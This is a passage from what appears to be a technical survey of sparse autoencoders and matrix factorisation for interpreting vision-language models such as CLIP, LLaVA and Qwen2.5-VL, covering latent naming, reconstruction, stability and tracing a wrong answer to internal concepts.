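| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions represent z with two active latents. With TopK, 0.90 times the first vector plus 0.60 times the second gives back z, up to rounding. The ReLU version needs its negative bias to set latent 4 to zero, but the bias also lowers latents 1 and 2, so the reconstruction shrinks to (0.73, 0.33, −0.03).

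To name latent 1, a researcher runs the model on many images and looks at those that activate the latent most. If they all show wheelchairs, and the top images for latent 2 show elderly people, the photograph becomes 0.90 "wheelchair" plus 0.60 "elderly person". However, the top images show only the extreme end of a latent's range. Latent 1 might reach 3.0 on wheelchairs and 0.90 on walking frames, prams and shopping trolleys. "Frame with handles" would then be a better name, and an activation of 0.90 on a walking frame would not be a mistake. So it also makes sense to look at images that activate the latent about as strongly as the photograph under investigation.

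An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually automate the naming. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) did this for SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL, a generative VLM. For each latent, they collected images that activated it and masked the inactive patches. One VLM described each masked image, and a language model summarised the descriptions. At layer 5, this produced a summary for 98.8% of latents, compared with 66.4% when a single model summarised the masked images directly. These figures count latents that received a summary, whether or not it was correct.

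The choice of example images can also make a latent seem more specific than it is. Liao and colleagues rank images by activation multiplied by how well the active patches match a coherent region. In one example, a latent for rice responded more strongly to a similarly coloured shelf than to rice, but the ranking moved the shelf down the list. That gives the latent a simpler name, but anyone debugging the model would want to know about the shelf. Another latent's images suggested "pug dog", but the text that activated it was the word "umpire".

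### Matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is an older way to learn a dictionary. It stacks the activations of many images as the columns of a matrix A and approximates A as the product UV of two smaller matrices. Each column of U is a concept vector, and each column of V gives the concept weights for one image. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

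NMF suits older image networks whose activations come out of a ReLU and are never negative. Transformer activations can be positive or negative. Semi-NMF handles them by allowing negative values in the concept vectors while keeping the weights non-negative.

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) treats NMF and SAEs as one problem with different constraints. Both learn a dictionary and weights that reproduce the activations. NMF requires both to be non-negative, while an SAE computes the weights with an encoder and limits how many are active. In practice, NMF is often used to extract a few dozen concepts from the images of one class, and it has to solve for new weights for each new image. An SAE learns thousands of concepts from a varied collection and uses its encoder to compute the weights for any new image.

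Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared five dictionary-learning methods on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions. They used four models: CLIP, the similar dual encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which was trained to predict images and text piece by piece. With the same number of active concepts, the SAEs reconstructed embeddings better than Semi-NMF on every model, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs. This is good evidence for using SAEs on large, mixed collections, but weaker evidence for using them on a single class or word, where twenty concepts may be enough.

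### Where to attach a dictionary

One can attach a dictionary at several points in a VLM, and the choice determines which errors it can reveal.

An SAE trained on the vision encoder's patches decomposes one vector per patch, so each latent comes with a map of where in the image it was active. This makes it a natural way to check whether an encoder represented a walking frame as a wheelchair. The map is approximate because, by the later layers, each patch vector also carries information from other patches. *SAVERA* (2026) mentions two examples. PatchSAE examines fine-grained visual concepts and how they change when a model is adapted to a new task, and Pach and colleagues showed that changing SAE latents in the vision encoder can change what a generative VLM writes. VisualScratchpad, which produced the wheelchair example, also works on patches. Patch latents alone can't show whether the language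 model used a concept.

*The shared image-text space.* A dictionary for CLIP's final embeddings decomposes the vector that CLIP uses for classification. It can learn from captions as well as images, so text can help name the latents. But each image has only one such vector, so the dictionary can't show where in the image a concept appears. It is also of limited use for a model like LLaVA, which uses the patch vectors instead.

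A layer inside the language model combines the image with the question and the words the model has already written, so its concepts are closer to the answer. This layer is useful to examine when the encoder seems to have represented the picture correctly. However, a concept such as "sitting" may reflect the word the model is about to write, so its presence doesn't show that it came from the picture.

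### Concepts behind a predicted word

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, factorised representations inside a language model. Their main experiments used DePALM, a captioning model that connects CLIP's image encoder to OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers. The method builds a separate dictionary for each word of interest, for example "dog":

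1. It selects COCO images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
2. For each image, it takes the language model's vector at the position where the model predicts "dog", from the last layer before the model converts vectors into words.
3. It stacks these vectors into a matrix and applies Semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty, which gives 20 concepts.
4. It describes each concept by the five images with the largest weights.
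5. It also multiplies the concept vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vectors into word scores. The highest-scoring words, after filtering out fragments and stop words, become a second description.

The last step describes each concept in words without a separate captioning model. For "dog", the concepts included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running, and dogs with cats. One concept stood for hot dogs, so the representation at the word "dog" distinguishes the animal from the food.

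Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each test image was to the words of its strongest concept. For dogs, the average similarity was 0.61 with Semi-NMF, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. A simple baseline that used a few of the original vectors as its dictionary, without any factorisation, scored 0.55 on dogs but 0.67 on buses, where Semi-NMF scored 0.63. The main benefit of factorising was that the concepts were more varied. For dogs, the words of two Semi-NMF concepts overlapped by about 9% on average, compared with 37% for the baseline and 50% for K-means clustering. Using CLIP for this evaluation is a weakness because DePALM also uses a CLIP encoder, so both may make the same errors on an image.

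In early layers, a concept's words and images matched no better than chance, and the match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25. An auditor who decomposes an early layer this way would probably get meaningless words even if the layer contained useful visual information.

The first step is the main limitation for debugging, because the "dog" dictionary is learned only from images whose human captions mention a dog. If the model reports a dog where there is none, the method has to describe the error with concepts learned from correct cases. Parekh and colleagues also aimed to describe the representation and did not test whether the concepts caused the model to output "dog".

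Later work inside language models has moved towards one large dictionary for a whole layer. Liao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 latents per dimension and 256 latents active at a time. The SAEs use the same latents for image patches and text tokens, and explain over 99% of the variance in the activations. One dictionary therefore covers every word and image, including wrong answers. However, a person has far more latents to examine, and 256 active concepts per patch are too many for a short explanation.

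### Frequent concepts and rare ones

A learned dictionary is a poor basis for debugging if a second training run gives different concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. They then paired up the latents of two SAEs to maximize the total similarity between their vectors. The average similarity was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

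That figure averages over some latents on which the runs agreed closely and many more on which they hardly agreed. The 512 latents with the highest average activation accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their average similarity between runs was 0.92. The average for the remaining 3,584 can therefore have been at most about 0.05. The most active latents also changed little when the researchers varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image.

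Frequent latents represented things like "red" or "two women". Many rare latents were also coherent, such as those for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but each contributes so little to the total reconstruction that separate training runs may find different ones. This makes debugging harder, because individual errors often involve unusual concepts, such as wheelchairs. If an SAE has no latent for wheelchairs, the model may still represent them, and another run might find the direction. Retraining the SAE from a different initialization is an easy way to check any explanation that depends on a rare latent.

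### Why concepts split by modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a single latent seldom activates on both an image and the matching word, such as a photograph of a surfboard and the word "surfboard", even if CLIP puts the two close together. They gave each latent a modality score, its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A latent with a score of 1 activates only on images, and one with a score of 0 activates only on texts. In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1, and those in between accounted for almost none of the total activation.

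The image latents and text latents are still related. The Bridge Score measures this for a pair of latents i and j by multiplying two numbers:

Bᵢⱼ = (average of hᵢ on an image × hⱼ on its caption) × (cosine between the vectors of i and j).

The score is high only if the two latents tend to be active on matching image-caption pairs and point in similar directions. For example, a latent for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a group of latents for related descriptions. Such links could help researchers name an image latent, because they can read the captions that activate the latents linked to it.

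Researchers have offered three explanations for the split, and they lead to different remedies. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute it to the SAE's selection step, TopK, which keeps only the highest scores. Many latent vectors are almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts, so images and texts could in principle share their content. But if texts consistently score slightly higher than images on some latent, that latent may pass the cut-off for texts and never for images.

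Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) argue that the models themselves use different directions for the same concept in images and text. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for latents that were active on matching image-text pairs. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their vectors was only 0.58. Across four models, even latent pairs with correlations above 0.8 rarely had vectors that pointed in the same direction.

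Training would then favour separate latents for the two baseball directions. A single latent that served both equally well would at best point halfway between them, losing 21% of the squared length of each. Two latents would lose nothing, and they would incur no extra penalty because only one is active on any given input. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove more generally that when an SAE has at least two latents per concept and concepts are rare enough, the reconstruction loss is lowest, to a close approximation, if each modality has its own latents.

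Some of the measured difference could come from the SAEs rather than CLIP, since SAEs from two training runs on the same data differ in their rare latents. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference for frequent latents, because retraining on SigLIP 2 gave an average cosine of 0.92 for them, well above 0.58.

The third explanation is that several dictionaries fit the same embeddings about equally well, and ordinary training does not favor the one with shared concepts. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* and changed the training to test it.

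### Aligned SAEs and the equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a concept common to images and texts should have the same energy, meaning the same average squared activation, in both. They build this into training by adding a term to the SAE's usual loss:

L = L_SAE − β × (average inner product of h_image and h_text over matching pairs),

where each h has length one and β is about 0.0001. The term rewards an image and its caption for activating the same latents in similar proportions. That is more than the assumption requires, since two latents can have equal average energy without being active on matching pairs. The SAE itself picks its latents one after another, each time looking for the one that best matches what the previous ones left unexplained.

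Such a reward could create shared concepts that the model doesn't have, but it did no harm when the researchers tested it on artificial embeddings whose true concepts they knew. When images and texts used different directions for the same concept, the standard and the aligned SAE recovered the dictionary equally well. When images and texts used the same direction, the standard SAE identified the concepts' usage with an accuracy of 0.29. The aligned SAE did better, but still reached only 0.52.

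One of the main measures on real models was the contribution of shared latents to the match between images and captions, divided by the contribution of latents that respond to only one modality. A ratio above 1 means the shared latents contribute more.

| Model | Variance explained, standard → aligned | Ratio, standard → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.33 → 4.23 |
| CLIP, larger | 0.793 → 0.787 | 1.57 → 4.09 |
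| OpenCLIP, smaller | 0.754 → 0.742 | 4.07 → 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 0.755 → 0.747 | 8.74 → 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 1.37 → 2.18 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.71 → 1.48 |

The ratio rose in every model, and reconstruction worsened only slightly. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that the increase was more than tenfold across models, but only the smaller CLIP model showed an increase that large. In the other models, it ranged from 1.6-fold to 3.9-fold.

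They also removed the single-modality latents from the reconstructed embeddings. This nearly closed the modality gap, and retrieval of matching images and texts hardly changed for five of the six models. The exception was again the smaller CLIP model, whose recall dropped by 0.125. For most of these models, the single-modality latents therefore seem to hold information such as cropping artefacts in images or typical name patterns in texts, and little that helps match an image to its caption.

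These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that images and texts always use different directions, because forcing them to share latents should then noticeably worsen the reconstruction. However, the researchers chose the strength of the extra term to keep the loss of explained variance below 0.05, and five of six models did show a small loss. Many concepts probably have image and text directions similar enough to share a latent with little loss, while others don't.

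Lee, Kwon and colleagues avoid the compromise by keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their latents after training. They report better reconstruction, retrieval and steering than with a shared SAE. This helps someone debugging an image classifier, because the image dictionary stays as accurate as possible and the matching text latents are used only to name its latents. *SAVERA* also mentions VL-SAE, which aims for a single set of concepts for both modalities, and its own design combines a shared encoder with a separate decoder for each modality.

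### Structured SAEs

Liao and colleagues studied latents inside the language model of Qwen2.5-VL. Of the latents they could summarise, between 66% and 77% had both an image and a text description, but the two descriptions were consistent in only about 30% of these cases. Many latents also activated on scattered parts of the picture. For example, a latent for a park bench covered some of the grass.

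Their structured SAE is meant to fix this by taking image regions into account during training. It groups the patches of each image by how much they attend to one another and how close together they are, then applies two additional penalties. One penalises a latent for being active in several regions, and the other encourages the patches of a region to use the same few latents. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, depending on the layer. The overlap score favours the method somewhat, because it uses the same kind of grouping as the training. The first penalty could also discourage a latent from being active on two wheelchairs in different parts of an image.

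With structured training, the consistency between image and text descriptions rose in every layer, for example from 32.7% to 36.6% at layer 10. But that percentage covers only latents with both descriptions, and their share at layer 10 fell from 77.0% to 48.2%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all summarised latents that have consistent image and text descriptions, which fell from about 25% to about 18%. The same calculation gives a small gain at layer 5 and losses at layers 15 and 20. Structured training therefore seems to help mainly with visual concepts that fit one region, and it often reduces the number of concepts that connect pictures with words.

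### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin and colleagues change the VLM itself. Their model, Sparse CLIP, widens CLIP's final projection 72-fold, to 55,296 dimensions, and uses a ReLU to make all embedding values non-negative. Training with the usual contrastive loss then produces sparse embeddings without a decoder, a reconstruction loss or an explicit sparsity penalty. In smaller experiments, a wider projection improved accuracy only in combination with the ReLU, and forcing sparsity from the start with TopK or an L1 penalty gave worse results.

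Since the loss compares images with texts directly in this space, most of the resulting features respond to both, which makes them easy to name. The researchers ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The names for the dog, cat and David Beckham features matched their top images well. Some features would have had different names earlier in training. The Beckham feature, for example, had first responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling.

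Sparse CLIP averaged 75.6% on six general classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. On ImageNet alone it was slightly worse, at 77.1% against 78.0%. It was also worse at retrieval, putting a correct caption first for 59.9% of COCO images, compared with 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that it focuses on an image's main subject, while the captions describe several things. If so, it may miss small objects at the edge of a picture.

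Sparse CLIP still activates about 390 to 470 features per image, depending on the dataset, far more than a SpLiCE decomposition uses. A user would have to pick out the features that affect a particular answer. To show that this can work, the researchers connected Sparse CLIP to a language model and changed individual features. Suppressing the "dog" features and boosting the "cat" features made the model describe a dog as a cat, although stronger changes to many features at once often garbled its answers.

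Sparse CLIP is an option for developers who are about to train a new encoder and can accept 14% more parameters in its vision part. It doesn't help explain a model already in use, because its features belong to a different network. To find out why an existing LLaVA model answered "sitting", developers still have to learn a dictionary from that model's own activations.

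## Testing whether a decomposition describes the model

Suppose developers train an SAE on a LLaVA model they already use, and find a latent named "wheelchair" active on the walking frame. This helps explain the answer "sitting" only if the latent responds only to wheelchairs and "wheelchair" is the right name for it. The SAE also has to reconstruct the activations well, or its concepts may not include the real cause. A second training run should also find the latent, so that other people can check the result. An SAE can meet any three of these requirements without meeting the fourth.

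### Reconstruction

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, also written R²:

1 − (average of ‖z − ẑ‖²) / (average of ‖z − z̄‖²),

where ẑ is the reconstruction of z and z̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

A set of linear probes can fail this test while meeting the other requirements. A linear probe is a direction found by training a simple classifier on labelled images, for example of people with and without wheelchairs. With good labels, each probe responds to one concept, has the right name from the start, and changes little when retrained. But thirty probes can reconstruct only a small part of an activation with 1,024 dimensions. If the model answered "sitting" because of an armchair reflected in a window, and no probe covers armchairs, the active probes could form a plausible explanation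 that omits the cause. An audit would also miss patterns in anything the dictionary leaves out.

SAEs tend to score well on this measure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on the patch activations of three vision encoders, and these explained between 89% and 99% of the variance. But the score means little without the number of active latents. On a typical patch, their plain ReLU SAEs activated about half of all latents and their TopK SAEs about a fifth, too many to give a short list of concepts. A third design, which picks latents one after another, also explained 89% to 99% of the variance with only 0.8% of its latents active.

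Average explained variance can also be high when a dictionary is missing a rare concept. Suppose each activation is a sum of about 20 equally strong concepts, and "wheelchair" is one of the concepts in one image in a thousand. A dictionary with no vector for wheelchairs then loses only about 0.005 percentage points of explained variance. Anyone investigating a particular photograph should therefore measure the error on that photograph and check that the reconstruction leads to the same answer, because reconstructions from SpLiCE and GRACE often don't.

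### One concept per latent

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, can fail only the requirement that each component represent a single concept. With all its components, it reconstructs every activation exactly, and it gives the same components each time it is run on the same data. A component could also be labeled accurately, perhaps as "buses, or dogs on grass". But removing that component would change several things at once, so someone debugging the model could not tell which of them had affected its answer.

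SAEs rely on sparsity to avoid such mixtures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using artificial activations whose concepts they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of total and active latents.

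When all concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns dictionaries nested inside one another) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. In a more realistic version, where some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

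The artificial concepts occur independently of each other, which makes the test easier than decomposing a real model. But the test is probably harder in another way, because it has one active concept for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real language model typically used one active latent for every 14. We therefore can't use the recovery rates to estimate what share of a real model's concepts an SAE finds. The test does show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while missing most of the artificial concepts.

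Nobody knows the true concepts of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. In one, the concept vectors stayed at random values and only the encoder learned. In another, the vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only its thresholds and the concept vectors were learned. If the standard tests detect meaningful concepts, ordinary SAEs should easily outscore all three.

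The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most useful latent identifies a property, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
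|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Vectors kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Vectors fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one whose vectors had to stay near their starting points.

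These results count against the tests more than against SAEs. The baseline that did best is not very random, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. The baseline's encoder is also trained, so it can learn to respond to a real concept. The two baselines with completely fixed parts had clearly lower editing scores, and editing is the closest of these tests to what a debugger does. Across all the models and layers tested, full training gave significantly better probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and better editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

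For images, the only test was to inspect examples from trained and random SAEs on four CLIP layers. The trained SAEs had some clearer concepts in two layers, but many latents in the other two were ambiguous.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured this for vision using two datasets in which people had marked what each picture shows. CUB contains birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as the pattern on the breast, and COCO lists the objects in each scene. For every attribute, they looked for the latent that was active on most of the pictures with the attribute and few of the others. Since an SAE may split one concept among several latents, they then included as many as two more latents that covered pictures the first had missed, and counted the attribute as present if any of the three was active.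 Combining latents this way works when they stand for different kinds of wheelchair. It fails for "striped belly", which Klotz and colleagues give as an example, because combining a latent for stripes with one for bellies would count the attribute as present in any picture with either.

A latent can match an attribute only because the two occur together, as a latent for water might match the bill shape of ducks. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs, changing a solid breast to a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street, while leaving the rest unchanged. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the matching was right, the latents for "spotted" should switch on after the edit and those for "solid" should switch off. They scored the matching by counting how often this happened and subtracting changes in the wrong direction.

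Trained SAEs clearly passed. The score fell almost to zero for an SAE with untrained weights and for random activations, and the match with annotations also dropped. Some popular measures did not distinguish trained from untrained SAEs. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's images are, hardly changed when an untrained SAE replaced the trained ones. Another, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, even went up.

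This is the best evidence here that SAEs learn visual concepts and don't just reconstruct activations. It is not decisive, because the baseline was an untrained SAE, which is easier to beat than one whose encoder has learned to use random vectors. Running the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues on the edited photographs would be a more demanding test. The scoring is also coarse. It records only whether a latent is active, so a latent that dropped from 3.0 on a wheelchair to 0.9 on a walking frame would count as unchanged.

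Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents and found that larger ones did not always do better. For TopK SAEs on CUB, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response to edits improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 latents and then declined for most designs. They recommend moderate sizes, but that advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much larger image collections, where dictionaries of 30,000 latents are common. At every size, the SAEs matched the annotations much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings did, so CLIP had encoded information about these attributes that the SAEs did not separate into individual latents.

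### The right name

A latent can have the wrong name even if it responds only to wheelchairs and recurs in every training run. If all its top images come from hospitals, someone may call it "hospital". If a debugger then removes it and the answer changes to "standing", they have found a real cause but misdescribed it. The developers might then add hospital photographs to the training data instead of the pictures of walking frames it needed.

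The obvious way to test a latent's name is to use it to predict which pictures activate the latent. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pictures that activated a latent and pictures that did not, and asked for a description. They then gave GPT-4.1 only the description and up to 200 new pictures, half of which activated the latent, and asked it which ones showed the concept. The researchers scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of activating pictures it found with the share of its choices that were correct. Guessing would score about 50%.

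With the best settings, names for SAE latents scored 67% on computer-generated faces, 70% on microscope slides of tissue and 71% on satellite images. These scores are better than chance, but too low to rely on a single name. The naming procedure is not the main problem, because when Meissen and colleagues replaced the latents on the face dataset with linear probes for known attributes, the automatic names scored 85% to 88%, and the true names 88%. Many SAE latents probably have no single meaning that a short phrase could capture, so a low score can indicate a mixed latent as well as a bad name. GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged most of the names, so the test will not reveal anything it consistently misunderstands.

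Researchers often name a latent from the pictures that activate it most, but on tissue slides these pictures gave a score of 64%, compared with 70% for a broader selection. One latent for weakly stained tissue was most active on slides with no tissue at all. Satellite images showed the same pattern, but the strongest examples worked well for faces. Adding random pictures that did not activate the latent raised the score on faces from 62% to 66%.

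Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. These pairs gave the best names for faces, where one can remove glasses or a hat without changing anything else. For tissue and satellite images, the pairs made the names worse, perhaps because there is no obvious way to remove "open water" from a picture of the sea.

Chiaburu and colleagues used a harder task, predicting how active a latent would be in each part of an image. They divided images into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA describe each square. A language model named the latent from some of these descriptions and used the name to predict activations for others. They scored each SAE by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over latents. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 SAEs, even though all of them reconstructed their input activations well.

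These low scores are hard to interpret because the captions may have lost the concept before the naming began. LLaVA was prompted to describe textures, shapes and colours in a sixteenth of an image, and a wheelchair may not fit in one square. The captions did carry some information, since shuffling them reduced the score in one test from 0.35 to about zero. In a study with 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the study covered only two latents and 14 images.

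Despite the paper's title, the scores also don't settle whether the linear representation hypothesis is true. A model could store concepts as directions that the SAE fails to find or the captions fail to describe. The study better supports a narrower claim, that no single measure can replace the others. The monosemanticity score and the prediction score were not clearly related. SAEs with fewer active latents also had concept vectors that were more alike, whereas the hypothesis would lead one to expect sparse activations and nearly perpendicular vectors together.

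### Local and image-wide latents

Even a correct name can leave open how much of the picture a latent draws on. "Dog" might mean a patch of fur or a whole animal. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, separate these cases with a test that needs no names:

1. They take a picture that strongly activates the latent and cut two crops from it, one of them shifted by a single patch down and to the right.
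2. Most patches appear in both crops with exactly the same pixels. Only their positions and part of their surroundings differ.
3. They map where the latent is active in the shared area of each crop and measure how far the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other.
4. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared area and average the result over five pictures.

A latent for fur keeps activating on the fur and scores close to zero. Other latents start activating on different patches even though those patches have not changed, which suggests that these latents depend on the whole image.

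In one large CLIP encoder, 4,881 of 32,768 latents scored above 0.20, the cut-off Ro, Choi and Kim chose for image-wide latents. At that encoder's resolution, a score above 0.20 means the activation moved at least four patches on average. In two other CLIP encoders, 29% and 32% of latents were above the cut-offs. Much of these latents' activation falls on outlier patches, which have unusually long vectors and often lie in plain background. Earlier research found that vision transformers use such patches to store information about the whole image.

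To see what the local and image-wide latents do, Ro, Choi and Kim subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on what remained. In the large encoder, removing the local latents cut the score for outlining objects from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the image-wide ones lowered it only to 26.4. Some of that gap may exist because there were almost six times as many local latents. The division was less clear for recognising the main object. In a higher-resolution version of the encoder, removing either group slightly improved accuracy.

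People debugging a model often use a latent's position as evidence. If the wheelchair latent is local and active on the walking frame, the encoder probably encoded the frame as a wheelchair. If the latent is image-wide, it might be active on a patch of bare wall, and that would not show what in the picture triggered it. Image-wide latents can also mislead automatic naming. For example, Liao and colleagues' procedure hides all inactive patches before asking for a description, so it could name such a latent "wall".

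### Finding the same concepts again

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measure stability much as Papadimitriou and colleagues did, by averaging the cosine similarity between paired concept vectors from two training runs. The average was about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, compared with 0.16 for the SAEs on SigLIP 2. In one example, the second most important concept for rabbits in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another.

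An average of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts return and half don't, or that all of them return in altered form. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that language models are closer to the first case, with most latents having either a close counterpart in the second run or a largely unrelated one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

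Some unshared latents pass every other test. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the second run was 0.10. If a debugger's explanation relies on a latent like this, a second team that trains its own SAE won't find the latent and cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake.

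This could mean that the model has more concepts than one SAE can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations, and each run produces one of them. The good descriptions seem to favour the first interpretation, but Korznikov and colleagues found that latents with nearly random vectors also got good descriptions, which weakens that argument. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a source of ideas to test, but it gives up the hope that an audit could go through all of a model's concepts and show that a harmful one is absent.

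Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that plain ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and that smaller dictionaries and longer training helped. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs recovered the most concepts in the artificial test, however, so there is a trade-off between stability and concept recovery. A second run tests stability only if it starts from different random weights. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, all started from the same weights, so latents that match between them may partly reflect the shared start.

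Fel and colleagues respond to the instability by changing the SAE. In an ordinary SAE, a concept vector can point anywhere, including to regions where the model never produces an activation. In their archetypal SAE, each concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA,

where the rows of A are activations, the rows of D are the concept vectors, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one. This leaves less room for two runs to drift apart. A relaxed version lets the vectors move slightly away from these averages. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as older methods such as matrix factorisation, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as a standard SAE. They also report that it was better at recovering known classification directions and at separating objects in artificially mixed images.

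The constraint may make debugging harder. If every wheelchair in the training images has someone sitting in it, any average of activations that includes a wheelchair also includes a sitting person. An ordinary SAE could still learn a separate wheelchair direction, because people sit on other things too, but an archetypal SAE could do so only as far as the relaxation allows. Its "wheelchair" direction might then always contain some "sitting", and someone debugging the walking frame case would want to separate those two concepts.

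A stable dictionary can still be wrong. SpLiCE uses the same word list every time, but it can list "wheelchair" for a picture that doesn't contain one. If developers publish the SAE itself, other teams can check what an unstable latent does by running the SAE on new pictures and repeating the ablation. They would still need further training runs to find out whether the latent also appears from other random starts.

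## Tracing a wrong answer to an internal concept

Someone with a well-tested dictionary can list the concepts that were active when a model gave a wrong answer. The list is often long, and most of it may describe the picture correctly. To explain the mistake, a debugger has to find an erroneous activation, which meets two conditions:

1. The image does not warrant the concept.
2. Removing the concept changes the wrong answer.

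A concept that the image doesn't support may have no effect on the answer, and one that does affect the answer may be accurate. Removing "elderly person" might change the model's answer to "standing", perhaps because the model associates old age with sitting. But the photograph does show an elderly person, so the vision encoder represented that correctly and the error came from how the language model used it.

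Both conditions take some judgement. Whether the image warrants a latent depends on what the latent responds to, not on its label. The content of the new answer also matters. If a chair concept caused the error, ablating it should change the answer to "standing", whereas a garbled sentence would show only that the ablation had damaged the representation.

### How VisualScratchpad finds candidates

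Lim and colleagues built VisualScratchpad, an interactive tool, to find and test such concepts. Its SAE has 32,768 latents and decomposes the patch vectors of a large CLIP encoder. Their case studies use layer 18, where most latents represent objects. LLaVA-Next takes its patch vectors from layer 22, so an ablation at layer 18 passes through four more encoder layers before it reaches the language model.

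To select which active latents to show, VisualScratchpad uses the language model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each patch. It averages these weights over all layers and attention heads, multiplies a latent's activation on each patch by the attention to that patch, and adds up the results. Averaging each latent over all patches without these weights would let large background objects dominate.

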